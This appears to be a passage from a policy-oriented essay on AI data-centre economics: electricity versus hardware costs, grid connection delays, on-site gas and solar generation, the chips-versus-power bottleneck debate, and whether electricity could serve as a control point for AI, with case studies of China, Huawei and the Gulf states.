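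That did not happen at the largest operators. Hamilton, by then at Amazon, updated his model in 2010. Miller (2010), in *Hamilton: Servers Dominate Data Center Costs*, reported that servers took 57% of the cost, network equipment 8%, and power distribution and cooling 18%. That leaves at most 17% for electricity and everything else, so the power-linked share had fallen to 35% or less, partly because Hamilton now counted network equipment as a separate cost. Koomey and colleagues put electricity at about 10% of the annual cost of a data centre in 2009, and Epoch AI puts it at 7% for an AI site in 2026. The two sites differ in many ways, but the share has not risen after 17 years of progress in chips.

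Manufacturers soon adopted the remedy Barroso had recommended, putting several cores on one chip instead of making a single core ever faster, which takes a lot of power. One of AMD's first dual-core server chips did about 1.8 times the work of its single-core equivalent for less than 7% more power. Barroso expected this to help for only two or three generations of chips. Operators also cut the overhead, from a PUE of 2 in Belady's calculation to 1.14 in Epoch AI's. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, companies in the 2010s also moved work from their own inefficient data centres to the cloud, and operators kept their servers busier.

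Some of these remedies can't be repeated. Mytton points out that AI developers already use highly efficient data centres. Removing all remaining overhead from a site with a PUE of 1.14 would save only 12% of its electricity, so electricity's share of the cost now depends mostly on the chips.

The episode still gives a reason to doubt straight-line forecasts. When electricity costs 42% as much as the server over its life, buyers will pay noticeably more for a server that uses less, so manufacturers have a reason to make one. Both have little incentive when the figure is 10%. The incentive to improve efficiency therefore grows as the cost of electricity nears that of the hardware, and the resulting improvements slow further increases in electricity's relative cost.

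### What could bring the crossover forward

Competition could make chips cheaper by reducing chip makers' profits. Nvidia earns high margins, and Google, which designs its own chips and pays manufacturers to build them, gets more for its money. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on the sixth generation of Google's TPU bought about 2.6 times as much performance as the average dollar at the end of 2025. Part of that gap may reflect the chip's design, and part reflects Epoch AI's choice to count what Google paid its suppliers instead of a market price. If competition nevertheless made all servers 2.6 times cheaper without changing their power draw, electricity would rise from 7% of the annual cost to 11%, and the power-linked cost from 28% to about 45%. Such a fall in margins can happen only once, and it would shorten the 42-year case by about eight years.

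Longer lifetimes also make hardware cheaper per year. If progress in chips slows, owners will have less reason to replace old ones, and a server might earn money for ten years or more. Even if servers never wore out, owners would still need a return on the purchase price. At 8% a year, the hardware in Epoch AI's model would cost $1.9 billion annually instead of $5.8 billion. Electricity would then be only 13% of the total, though the power-linked cost would be just over half.

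A higher electricity price has a larger effect than either if it keeps rising for long enough. A single doubling of the price brings the 42-year crossover forward by 11 years, while a price that rises 3% a year faster than inflation brings the crossover down to 28 years. If efficiency grows 40% a year and price-performance grows 30%, the electricity price would have to rise nearly 8% a year faster than inflation just to keep electricity's share of the cost from shrinking.

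The most important assumption is that chips will keep becoming more energy-efficient. If their efficiency stopped improving now while performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, electricity would make up half the cost in six or seven years, according to the simplified calculation in which the building also gets cheaper. Efficiency stayed flat across Barroso's three generations of servers, so a stall can happen, and there is a physical reason to expect one eventually.

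### The limit that the price of energy sets

Each operation takes some energy, and no improvement in today's chips can reduce that amount to nothing. Epoch AI built technological limits into GATE, an economic model of how investment in AI might automate work and change growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) represents hardware by H, the number of operations per year that one dollar of hardware can perform. An H100 at $30,000 gives about 10^18. Research spending makes H grow, but the model multiplies the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as H approaches a maximum:

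- slowing factor = (log of the maximum − log of H now) ÷ (log of the maximum − log of H at the start)

This factor halves the rate of progress at the point halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale. The model's users can choose the maximum to match their own beliefs about technology.

The price of energy gives one way to set a limit on how much computation a dollar can buy. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model, a dollar buys 12 kilowatt-hours, or 43 million joules, which is enough for about 6×10^19 operations on H100s. For a separate limit, on how much heat the world's computers can give off, GATE uses a theoretical best of 4×10^15 FLOP per joule for chips made with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. At that efficiency, a dollar of electricity would be enough for about 1.7×10^23 operations, and a dollar could not buy more even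 if the chips and the building were free. Only cheaper energy or a different kind of computer would raise this limit. As hardware costs fell towards nothing, electricity would become the main cost, as it already is for cryptocurrency miners.

Over five years of use, an H100 performs about 5×10^18 operations per dollar of its price, so operations per dollar could grow by a factor of more than 30,000 before reaching the ceiling. Energy efficiency has less room to improve. If it grows 40% a year from the 2.1×10^12 FLOP per joule of Meta's chip in 2024, it would reach the theoretical best around 2047. The 42-year crossover in the table therefore can't happen as projected, because the efficiency trend would end first.

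If efficiency stalls, electricity's share of the cost depends on whether price-performance stalls too. If GATE's slowing factor applies to efficiency alone and price-performance keeps growing 49% a year, electricity reaches half the cost after about 16 years. If both slow in step, its share levels off at about 23%. Either could happen. Smaller transistors make chips both cheaper per operation and more efficient, so both trends would slow if transistors stopped shrinking. But manufacturers could keep cutting the price of a chip after its design stops improving, by automating their factories or accepting lower profits. Altman, for example, expects robots to make hardware ever more cheaply. Google's servers before 2005 are a partial precedent, since their performance per dollar kept rising while their efficiency stood still, though only for three generations.

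On the 16-year path, an operation would cost about 350 times less than it does now by the time electricity made up half of its cost. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would then raise the cost of an operation by half, but it would still be more than 200 times cheaper than it is today.

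## When power is scarce rather than expensive

Chip trends do not suggest that electricity bills will soon overtake hardware costs. But since 2024, the largest buyers of AI chips have complained about power, mostly about not being able to get it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Replace the Inflation Reduction Act with FUEL-AI*, energy is a small share of AI's costs but still a critical operational constraint.

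### What a missing kilowatt is worth

Suppose a unit of compute takes one chip and one kilowatt, and a company can sell a year of it for $110. The chip, its server and its share of the building cost $93 a year, and the electricity costs $7. With 1,000 chips and a 600-kilowatt connection, the company can run only 600 chips. Another chip would earn it nothing because there is no power to run it. Another kilowatt would put an idle chip to work and bring in $110, so the company would pay up to $110 for a kilowatt that normally costs $7. If it instead had 1,000 kilowatts and 600 chips, another kilowatt would be worthless to it, and it would pay up to $103 for another chip, which is the $110 in revenue minus $7 for electricity.

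The binding constraint is the input that runs short first. It is power for the company with idle chips and chips for the company with spare power. Scarcity value is the most a buyer would pay for one more unit of that input. Electricity makes up 7% of the cost in both versions of the example, so one can't tell from its share of the cost whether it is the binding constraint.

The sums are larger at a real site. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimate in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that an AI cloud, a company that rents out AI servers, earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. All three work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres to the industry. At the rate Epoch AI's model site uses electricity, a kilowatt-hour that costs about 8 cents is worth $1.40 to $1.65 to an owner whose chips and building are ready and who lacks only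 power. A company that still has to buy its chips would pay at most 30 to 58 cents, because it must earn back what it spends on them.

The capital for that site costs $7.6 billion a year whether or not it runs, so a month's wait for a connection after the site is finished costs its owner about $630 million. That is more than the site's electricity costs in a year.

Buyers pay that much only when nothing cheaper is available, and the premiums in actual markets are smaller. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (2026), Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, also of SemiAnalysis, describe a market in delivery slots for gas turbines, where one slot sold for 16% above its original price, or 46% with all costs included. The premium was larger in PJM, the largest US grid, which covers the area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM's electricity suppliers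 pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, and these payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion at the 2025 auction, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

### From request to switched-on site

A developer starts by asking the local utility or grid operator for a number of megawatts at a particular place. US grids mostly take requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so developers often file one project in several places. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, 68% of them from developers who controlled no land, according to Pandey and colleagues. By October 2025 data centre requests in the queue of ERCOT, the main Texas grid, totalled 143.5 gigawatts, far more than the grid's record demand of 85.9. SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity is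 Canceled* puts the national queue at more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) and describes the vast majority of it as speculative. The size of the queue is therefore weak evidence of how much power AI needs.

Engineers then simulate the grid at its busiest hours with the new site attached, and list the lines and transformers that it would overload. The developer gets an estimate of the upgrade costs and either drops out or asks for a design of the physical connection, which comes with another quote. After both sides sign an agreement, the utility starts building. If a project further up the queue withdraws, the upgrades it would have paid for may never be built, and the engineers have to repeat their studies for the projects behind it. One such repeat study raised an operating wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million. Many operators now study projects in groups, which reduces repetition.

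The most precise waiting times are for power plants, which go through a separate but similar queue. Plants that signed connection agreements in 2023 had requested them a median of 34 months earlier, according to Works in Progress. The median wait for the connection itself had reached 55 months by then, up from less than 20 in 2005. Data centres wait up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025, while approvals over the previous year totalled little more than one gigawatt.

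Even after signing an agreement, a data center may have to wait for power because the utility still needs transformers for the site's substation and other heavy equipment that manufacturers take years to deliver. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* describes a common case where a utility promises, say, 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because of this equipment. Power also often arrives in stages. When xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid.

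The building also has to be able to supply the power to its servers and keep them cool. In 2024 most data centres that rent out space could supply and cool only about 12 kilowatts per rack, according to *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). One eight-GPU Nvidia server drew 10.2 kilowatts, so a typical rack could support only one. Operators could fit in a second by leaving neighbouring racks empty, or they could install liquid cooling, which was expensive and sometimes impossible in an old building. Meta stopped work on data centres it had already planned and redesigned them for AI.

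Electricians work about 30% of the hours on a data-centre site. Holbrook and colleagues expect that share to approach 40% by 2030, and they forecast an industry shortage of 288,000 workers across all trades in 2027. Builders are responding by assembling more of the electrical and mechanical equipment in factories, which cuts licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85%.

### The case that power is the limit

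As early as March 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in an article's subtitle that data centres, not chips, limited the industry's ambitions. They compared their forecast of chip shipments with the capacity of more than 3,500 data centres in North America. Worldwide, they expected the computing equipment in data centres to need 96 gigawatts by 2026, up from 49 in 2023, with AI responsible for 90% of the increase. Much of their evidence concerned buildings that could not hold dense racks. They also corrected Musk's claim that AI compute was growing tenfold every six months, because supplies of two chip components were growing too slowly. By their own account, therefore, chips limited the industry's total growth, while data centres limited particular companies.

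CSIS went further in 2025 and called electricity the most acute constraint on American computing capacity. It noted that developers care far more about "speed-to-power", meaning how soon a site can get electricity, than about price. CSIS also explained why the shortage appeared so suddenly. Since 2010 the United States has added 172 gigawatts of generating capacity, for a total of 1,318, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. For planning purposes, PJM counts a nuclear plant at 95% of its rated output, a coal plant at 84%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. Applying those percentages to the whole country, CSIS found that dependable capacity had stagnated and might have fallen, which caused little trouble while demand was flat.

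The most direct evidence came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in late 2025. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported that, on a podcast with Altman, he described the risk of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" and said this was his problem at the time. A company with idle chips matches the case in the example above where power is the limit. In the longer quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025), he said he lacked "warm shells", the industry's term for buildings with power and cooling ready for servers, and talked about finishing buildings quickly enough close to power. He was therefore describing a shortage of finished, connected sites, which more power stations alone would not have ended. This was one company's position, though Microsoft is among the largest buyers of AI chips.

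Forecasts for the grid have since worsened. By April 2026 utilities in PJM had committed to supply 78 gigawatts to large new customers, while the power plants in development there would add only 36 gigawatts of dependable capacity, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit*. PJM has decided that new large customers who want guaranteed service must sign multi-year contracts with new power plants. SemiAnalysis calculates that spare dependable capacity across the country is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

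### Building a power plant on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are installing their own generators. The industry calls this power "behind the meter" because it reaches the servers without passing through the grid's meter. Some sites rely on it until the grid connection arrives and then keep the generators for backup, while others plan never to connect.

Most options run on natural gas. Gas turbines are either purpose-built industrial machines or adapted jet engines. Reciprocating engines work like car engines but produce up to 20 megawatts each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction rather than a flame, so they emit far less of the pollution that regulators limit. The costs and times below come from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025), except the cost of the large plant, which is a 2026 figure.

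| Type | Cost per kilowatt | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months for delivery, weeks to install |
| Adapted jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months for delivery, 2–4 weeks to install |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months for delivery, up to 10 months to install the larger ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install |
| Large plant with gas and steam turbines | About $1,500 | Orders accepted for 2028 and 2029, then 24–30 months to build |

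These delivery times suggest that on-site power is not a quick solution. xAI's 122-day build relied on rented turbines and truck-mounted engines that already existed. The stock of such machines is limited, and turbine makers are reluctant to add factories. GE, the largest of them, shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, just before the market collapsed. Its successor GE Vernova now plans 24 gigawatts a year, about what it made before 2016. Four Western companies make most of the blades, which need rare alloys and extremely precise machining.

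Turbine makers' order books have filled up. CSIS found in 2025 that deliveries stretched past 2028. By September 2026 the earliest open delivery slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Buyers turned to engines and fuel cells, whose makers are expanding faster. The engine maker INNIO, for example, expects to grow from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 in 2025 to 22 a year later.

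On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but that matters little to a company with expensive chips. A plant for an off-grid site with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. At the recovery factor Epoch AI's model uses for buildings, that is $0.65 billion a year. Even if gas and upkeep cost as much as the grid electricity they replaced, the site's annual cost would rise by only about 8%. The owner would lose almost as much if its finished buildings and chips sat idle for a month.

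An on-site power plant also needs more capacity than the computing equipment uses. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developers of a campus for OpenAI are installing more than 500 engines, with a total capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. The extra capacity is for peak cooling demand and spares. If every engine ran continuously and needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, mechanics would do more than 40 services a week.

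Training makes this harder because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At xAI's first Memphis site, the power draw jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out the shafts of turbines and generators, so xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them. A grid spreads these swings across many power plants.

Solar panels with batteries need no gas pipeline and have little trouble getting an air-pollution permit. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Redwood Materials, which reuses batteries from electric cars, have run a small site in Sparks, Nevada, on batteries and 12 megawatts of solar panels since June 2025, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. At that rate the site would be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the US grid at its average availability of 99.93%. A gigawatt site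 would need far more land, panels and batteries, and nobody has yet built one that runs only on solar panels and batteries.

Orders for on-site generation at AI data centres are well ahead of what is operating. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders, and expected plants running by the end of the year to support about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment in the United States. They describe delays at Oracle's Project Jupiter, a 1.3-gigawatt site in New Mexico for OpenAI. The developers applied in November 2025 to run gas turbines, withdrew in April 2026 after objections over air pollution, and switched to fuel cells. The gas pipeline was due to open in August 2026, but its builder still had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in spring 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028.

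### The case that chips are the limit

Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the 2024 warning about data centres, gave a different answer in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He said that chips were now the biggest bottleneck and that the United States could find the power it needed. He put the cost of an H100, counting everything from the server to the building, at $1.40 an hour over five years. If the price of power doubled, it would cost $1.50.

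Those ten cents are close to the electricity bill that Patel and his colleagues worked out in 2024 for a cluster of 20,480 H100s. The cluster would use about 249,000 megawatt-hours a year, which at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to 11.5 cents an hour for each chip. Patel also said that generating equipment could cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of a large gas plant, and add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a chip. This is plausible too. With cooling, each H100 in that cluster needs about 1.7 kilowatts, so the equipment would cost about $3,500 more per chip than a large gas plant, or five cents an hour at Epoch AI's recovery factor for buildings.

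AI labs were meanwhile paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s for two or three years. A high rent could reflect a shortage of chips, power or buildings, because it covers all three. But if powered space were the only shortage, owners would do best to replace their H100s with newer chips, which do more work per joule. Customers were signing new contracts for the old chips at rising prices, which suggests they couldn't get enough new ones. This isn't proof, because many older buildings can't cool the newest racks, and some owners had long contracts to honour.

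Patel expects ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, to be the limit on chip production by 2030, because it can't quickly make many more of them. He estimates that chipmakers will be able to produce at most about 200 gigawatts' worth of chips a year at the end of the decade. He thinks the world could eventually add a terawatt of power a year, because there are many ways to make electricity and the supply chains are much simpler than those for chips. He expects energy to become a serious bottleneck only when chips stop being one, perhaps around 2035.

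He also expects an enormous shortage of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which factories stack and package next to the processor. He and his colleagues had blamed memory and packaging in 2024 when they disputed Musk's growth figure. More electricity would not relieve a shortage of either.

Patel argues that much of the grid stands idle most of the time because operators build it for the hottest days of the year. He thinks batteries and power plants that run only at peak times could free about 20% of the US grid, or some 200 gigawatts. Ostrovsky cites a lower figure of 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours a year at zero power. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out to Power the AI* reports a Duke University study that likewise concluded the existing system could supply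 very large additions of data centres.

Developers can't use that capacity without new rules. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, no framework rewards large customers for cutting demand when power is scarce, and engineers assume that every site will draw its full load at the worst moment. Patel admits the regulation would not be easy. He also calls labour a "humongous constraint", although he thinks higher wages and factory-built equipment will overcome it.

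### Which input was binding, and where

Chips and powered sites can run short at the same time in different places. Chips are easy to ship, so a company without a powered building can rent space in someone else's. A local shortage of power limits the world's AI compute only when chips sit idle because no powered site anywhere can take them.

By that standard, chips limited the total until at least early 2024, though some buyers already lacked suitable buildings. In 2025 the limit in Northern Virginia was the grid connection, and late that year Microsoft was short of finished buildings with power. According to Patel, chips were again the general limit by March 2026, but delayed data centres had still kept several cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised. Microsoft has since signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site generation. Most of the evidence comes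 from the United States, and Musk excluded China from his warning of a power shortage.

Executives' statements deserve some skepticism. Jensen Huang has said that every future data centre will be power-limited, but he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. SemiAnalysis sells data on power equipment and has promoted on-site gas since 2025. Nadella's remark is more credible because it embarrassed his own company.

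The forecasts for 2030 depend on how quickly on-site power grows. Patel expects about half of the capacity that data centres add at the end of the decade to have its own generation. Holbrook and colleagues forecast that on-site power will at least double every year for several years. If it only doubles, the 3 gigawatts of late 2026 become 48 by the end of 2030, with 24 added in that last year. That would be half of all additions only if the year's total was about 48 gigawatts. Patel expects 200 gigawatts' worth of chips a year by then, and more than 70% of AI data centres are now in the United States. If that share held, American sites would need about 140 gigawatts of new capacity a year. On-site generation would have to much more than double each year, or the grid would have to supply far more than half of the new capacity. Otherwise power would limit how many chips could run in the United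 States, and the rest would go to other countries.

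## Whether power can be withheld as chips can

A developer that can't get power in one country can move its chips to another. To steer AI through electricity, a government therefore has to deny power to a particular developer at home without cutting off everyone else, and stop that developer from getting power abroad. The United States has tried to control chips in this way since 2022, and electricity can be judged by the features that make chips suitable for such control.

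### Four properties of a governable input

Sastry and colleagues trace the governability of compute to four properties. Compute is detectable by outsiders because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that it is practical to keep a particular user from getting it. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates, which gives rules something to measure. Its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, which stay dominant because nobody can add much production quickly.

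They rated compute high on all four properties, and no other input to AI matched it. They rated data, for example, low on detectability and concentration and medium on the other two. They did not rate electricity, which appears in their argument mainly as a sign that a large cluster exists. The electricity column below applies their definitions.

| Property | AI chips | Electricity | Reason for electricity's rating |
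|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High for large sites, low for small ones | A gigawatt site needs a large substation or its own power plant, while a single AI server draws about 10 kilowatts |
| Excludability | High | High inside a state's territory, low outside it | A utility can disconnect one customer but has no hold over customers on another country's grid |
| Quantifiability | High | High for energy, medium for compute | Meters record kilowatt-hours exactly, but the number of operations each one buys depends on the chip |
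| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Nearly every country generates electricity, from many fuels and with equipment from many makers |

Electricity does almost as well as chips on the properties that concern seeing and measuring. It does worse on the ones that concern denial.

### Keeping one user out

Compute is excludable partly because a chip busy with one developer's calculation can't do another's. Anyone who wants to run a calculation must own chips or rent them from a cloud company, and whoever holds the chips decides who uses them. Sastry and colleagues mention that a crude way to shut others out is to disconnect a chip from its network or power supply.

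Electricity also serves only one user at a time, and it reaches a large site through a particular line and substation, where a utility can switch off one customer without affecting the next. In one respect, it gives a government more control than chips do, because withholding it also affects the chips a developer already has. Those chips last for years, so blocking chip sales to the developer leaves them running. They need a continuous supply of electricity, however, and cutting it off would idle even chips bought long ago, and smuggled ones too if the authorities knew where they were. A developer can avoid this by generating its own power, but most on-site plants burn gas from a pipeline, which an authority can also close.

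Electricity is harder to withhold domestically because it has so many other uses. AI chips are built for AI, so a rule about selling them mostly affects AI developers. Hospitals, factories and ordinary data centres all buy the same electricity, so an authority has to know which customer to restrict and what that customer does with the power. Finding the building is not enough. Sastry and colleagues point out that most data centres also host other kinds of computing, and that telling the workloads apart would require the owners to monitor their customers and report on them.

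Abroad, the difference between chips and electricity is much larger, because export controls follow a product through its supply chain. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a case that shows both how far the controls reach and how they can be evaded. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculating, that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, got them by having another company, Sophgo, buy about $500 million of wafers. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that TSMC faced a $1 billion fine. The United States could thus punish a Taiwanese manufacturer over a Chinese customer, but only after Huawei had obtained enough dies for about 1.8 million chips.

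Patel and colleagues describe how Samsung memory also reached China, packaged with a cheap processor that made the shipment technically legal. They believe the packagers used weak solder so that the buyers could easily remove the memory.

Given these leaks, "high" is a generous rating for the excludability of chips abroad, but leaky controls can still leave a large gap. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that China produced 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States did in 2025, and they expect the figure to be 1–2% in 2026.

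No government has comparable control over foreign electricity. If American officials refused power to a data centre in Texas, it would not affect one in Norway or Inner Mongolia. Cables carry electricity mainly between neighbouring countries. Fuel travels further, but many countries sell gas and coal, and solar and wind power require no fuel supplier.

### Looking for a choke point in the power supply

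Export controls on chips are possible because the supply chain is extremely concentrated. In figures from before 2024 collected by Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia sold more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. The Dutch company ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, after decades of development that cost billions of dollars. A government that can influence ASML can influence every factory that needs those machines.

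Electricity generation has no equivalent, because there are many ways to generate power. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), solar panels make up 51% of the 86 gigawatts that American developers plan to add in 2026, batteries 28% and wind 14%. Gas and everything else account for the remaining 7%.

Individual kinds of power equipment can still have few suppliers. A few Western companies make most of the blades for large gas turbines, for example. If Western governments blocked turbine sales to a developer, it would lose one of the cheapest sources of steady power, but it could buy piston engines or fuel cells from one of the many other manufacturers that now supply off-grid data centres. A country would have even more alternatives. At least four fifths of the generating capacity China added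 in 2025 was wind or solar, which need no gas turbines.

Transformers are harder to do without, because a site on a high-voltage line needs them whatever fuel the power station burns. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that waits for a large one in North America average more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic, and can be as long as five. Each large transformer is custom-designed, and skilled workers are scarce.

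Long waits show that supply is slow, but not that a few suppliers control it, since customers can face queues at fifty factories as well as at one. Any concentration that does exist would not obviously favour the US government. North American buyers import most of their large transformers, and many critical parts come from China. Further up the supply chain, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund, puts China's share of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths at 80–90%. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of several other metals from late 2024.

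Even if a government controlled the world's supply of electrical transformers, withholding them from another country would be a clumsy way to steer AI, because it would hold back that country's homes, railways and hospitals along with its data centres. It would also be far more hostile than refusing to sell the country AI chips, and probably harder to keep up.

### China's supply of electricity

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about twice Germany's total capacity, according to official figures in Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). Solar made up 315 gigawatts of this and wind 119. The United States added 53 gigawatts that year. For 2026, Yicai's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* reports a forecast by the China Electricity Council, a trade body, that China will add about 400 gigawatts, while American developers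 plan to add 86. If both figures hold, China will add less than five times as much capacity as the United States, down from about ten times in 2025.

Capacity figures overstate dependable supply in a country that builds mostly solar and wind. As a crude test, applying PJM's planning percentages (13% for solar, 34% for onshore wind) reduces China's 434 gigawatts of new solar and wind to about 80 gigawatts of dependable supply. Adding the 109 gigawatts from all other sources gives at most 190. By the same test, American plans for 2026 come to about 10 gigawatts of solar and wind and at most 30 of batteries and everything else. China's additions are still much larger, and one year of them would supply several times the power that Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need by late 2027.

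China used 10.37 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than double the American total, according to the state-run newspaper China Daily. That is an average of about 1,180 gigawatts, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt would add less than 0.1% to demand.

After touring China's AI hubs, Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune (2026) put China's spare capacity at roughly 400 gigawatts by 2030, in an article about strategists at the investment bank Jefferies who had moved money out of American technology shares. One of them, Chris Wood, said that China had "unlimited access to cheap energy". A figure for spare capacity is of little use without an estimate of how much would be available on a windless evening, and people who have already bet on China have a reason to be enthusiastic.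 Their claim that energy is abundant fits the official statistics, but whether that abundance makes China the likely winner in AI depends on its chips.

### Making up for weaker chips with more power

Huawei has shown how a company can make up for an inferior chip by using more electricity. Its Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of these Ascend chips so that they work together as the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack do. The system fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and four with network switches. Copper cables can't carry that much data over such distances, so Huawei used 6,912 optical transceivers, which send data as light through glass fibre. Nvidia designed a similar system in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

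The power figures in this comparison come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 |
| Speed, in 16-bit operations per second | About 1.8×10^17 | 3×10^17 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Power for each 10^12 operations per second | 0.81 W | 1.87 W |

Huawei's system is therefore about 1.7 times as fast and draws nearly four times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel and colleagues put the ratio slightly higher, at 2.5. They consider this a drawback but say China is limited by silicon, not power.

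They estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough foreign memory for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. At CloudMatrix's power draw, those chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts before cooling, while Nvidia's racks would do the same work with one gigawatt. The extra 1.3 gigawatts is a quarter of one percent of the power capacity that China added in 2025. But extra electricity would not let Huawei make more than 1.6 million chips until it found more memory. In April 2025, China's own memory maker, CXMT, was a year away from producing a useful quantity, and the country's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, still depended on foreign machines and chemicals.

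In September 2025 Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, which raised electricity costs for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent because the domestic replacements use more energy. After several companies complained to regulators, local governments increased their electricity subsidies and cut the bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) adds that the discount depended on using domestic chips, and that Beijing had also banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that had received any state money. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the cheap power at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware. All these accounts of the subsidies come from a single Financial Times report from November 2025, which was based on unnamed sources.

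If the report is right, the discount offsets nearly all of the extra electricity cost. A Huawei system that uses 2.3 times the energy at half the price has an electricity bill only about 15% higher than an Nvidia system paying full price. But the subsidy does not cover the building and its cooling, which also have to handle 2.3 times the power. Facilities make up 21% of the annual cost in Epoch AI's model, and multiplying that share by 2.3 adds about 27% to the cost of an operation, against 1% for the subsidised electricity. Chinese building costs may well be lower, so these figures give only the proportions, but they show that the chips' inefficiency adds far more to China's construction costs than to its electricity costs.

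Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, observes in *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) that plentiful energy lets Huawei avoid engineering problems that Nvidia has to solve. Trivium expects China to build AI data centres far faster once it has enough chips.

The subsidies are also an example of a government steering AI developers through electricity, since local officials used the price of power to influence which chips companies bought. It is hard to say how much the price achieved by itself, because Beijing had already pushed companies towards the same choice by banning Nvidia's chips. The officials were also trying to build more AI data centres, while most people who propose power as a control point want to be able to slow or stop some of them.

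### What the Gulf states can offer

The United Arab Emirates and its neighbours present themselves to AI companies as places with plenty of energy and money. Van de Graaf describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover ten square miles. Its planners chose the location partly because it is close enough to Asia and Europe to give users in both quick responses.

Speed matters more to the companies than cheap energy, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They estimate that a major operator takes about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, while an American project has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Over its life,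 the UAE site is worth about 3.5% more than the American one.

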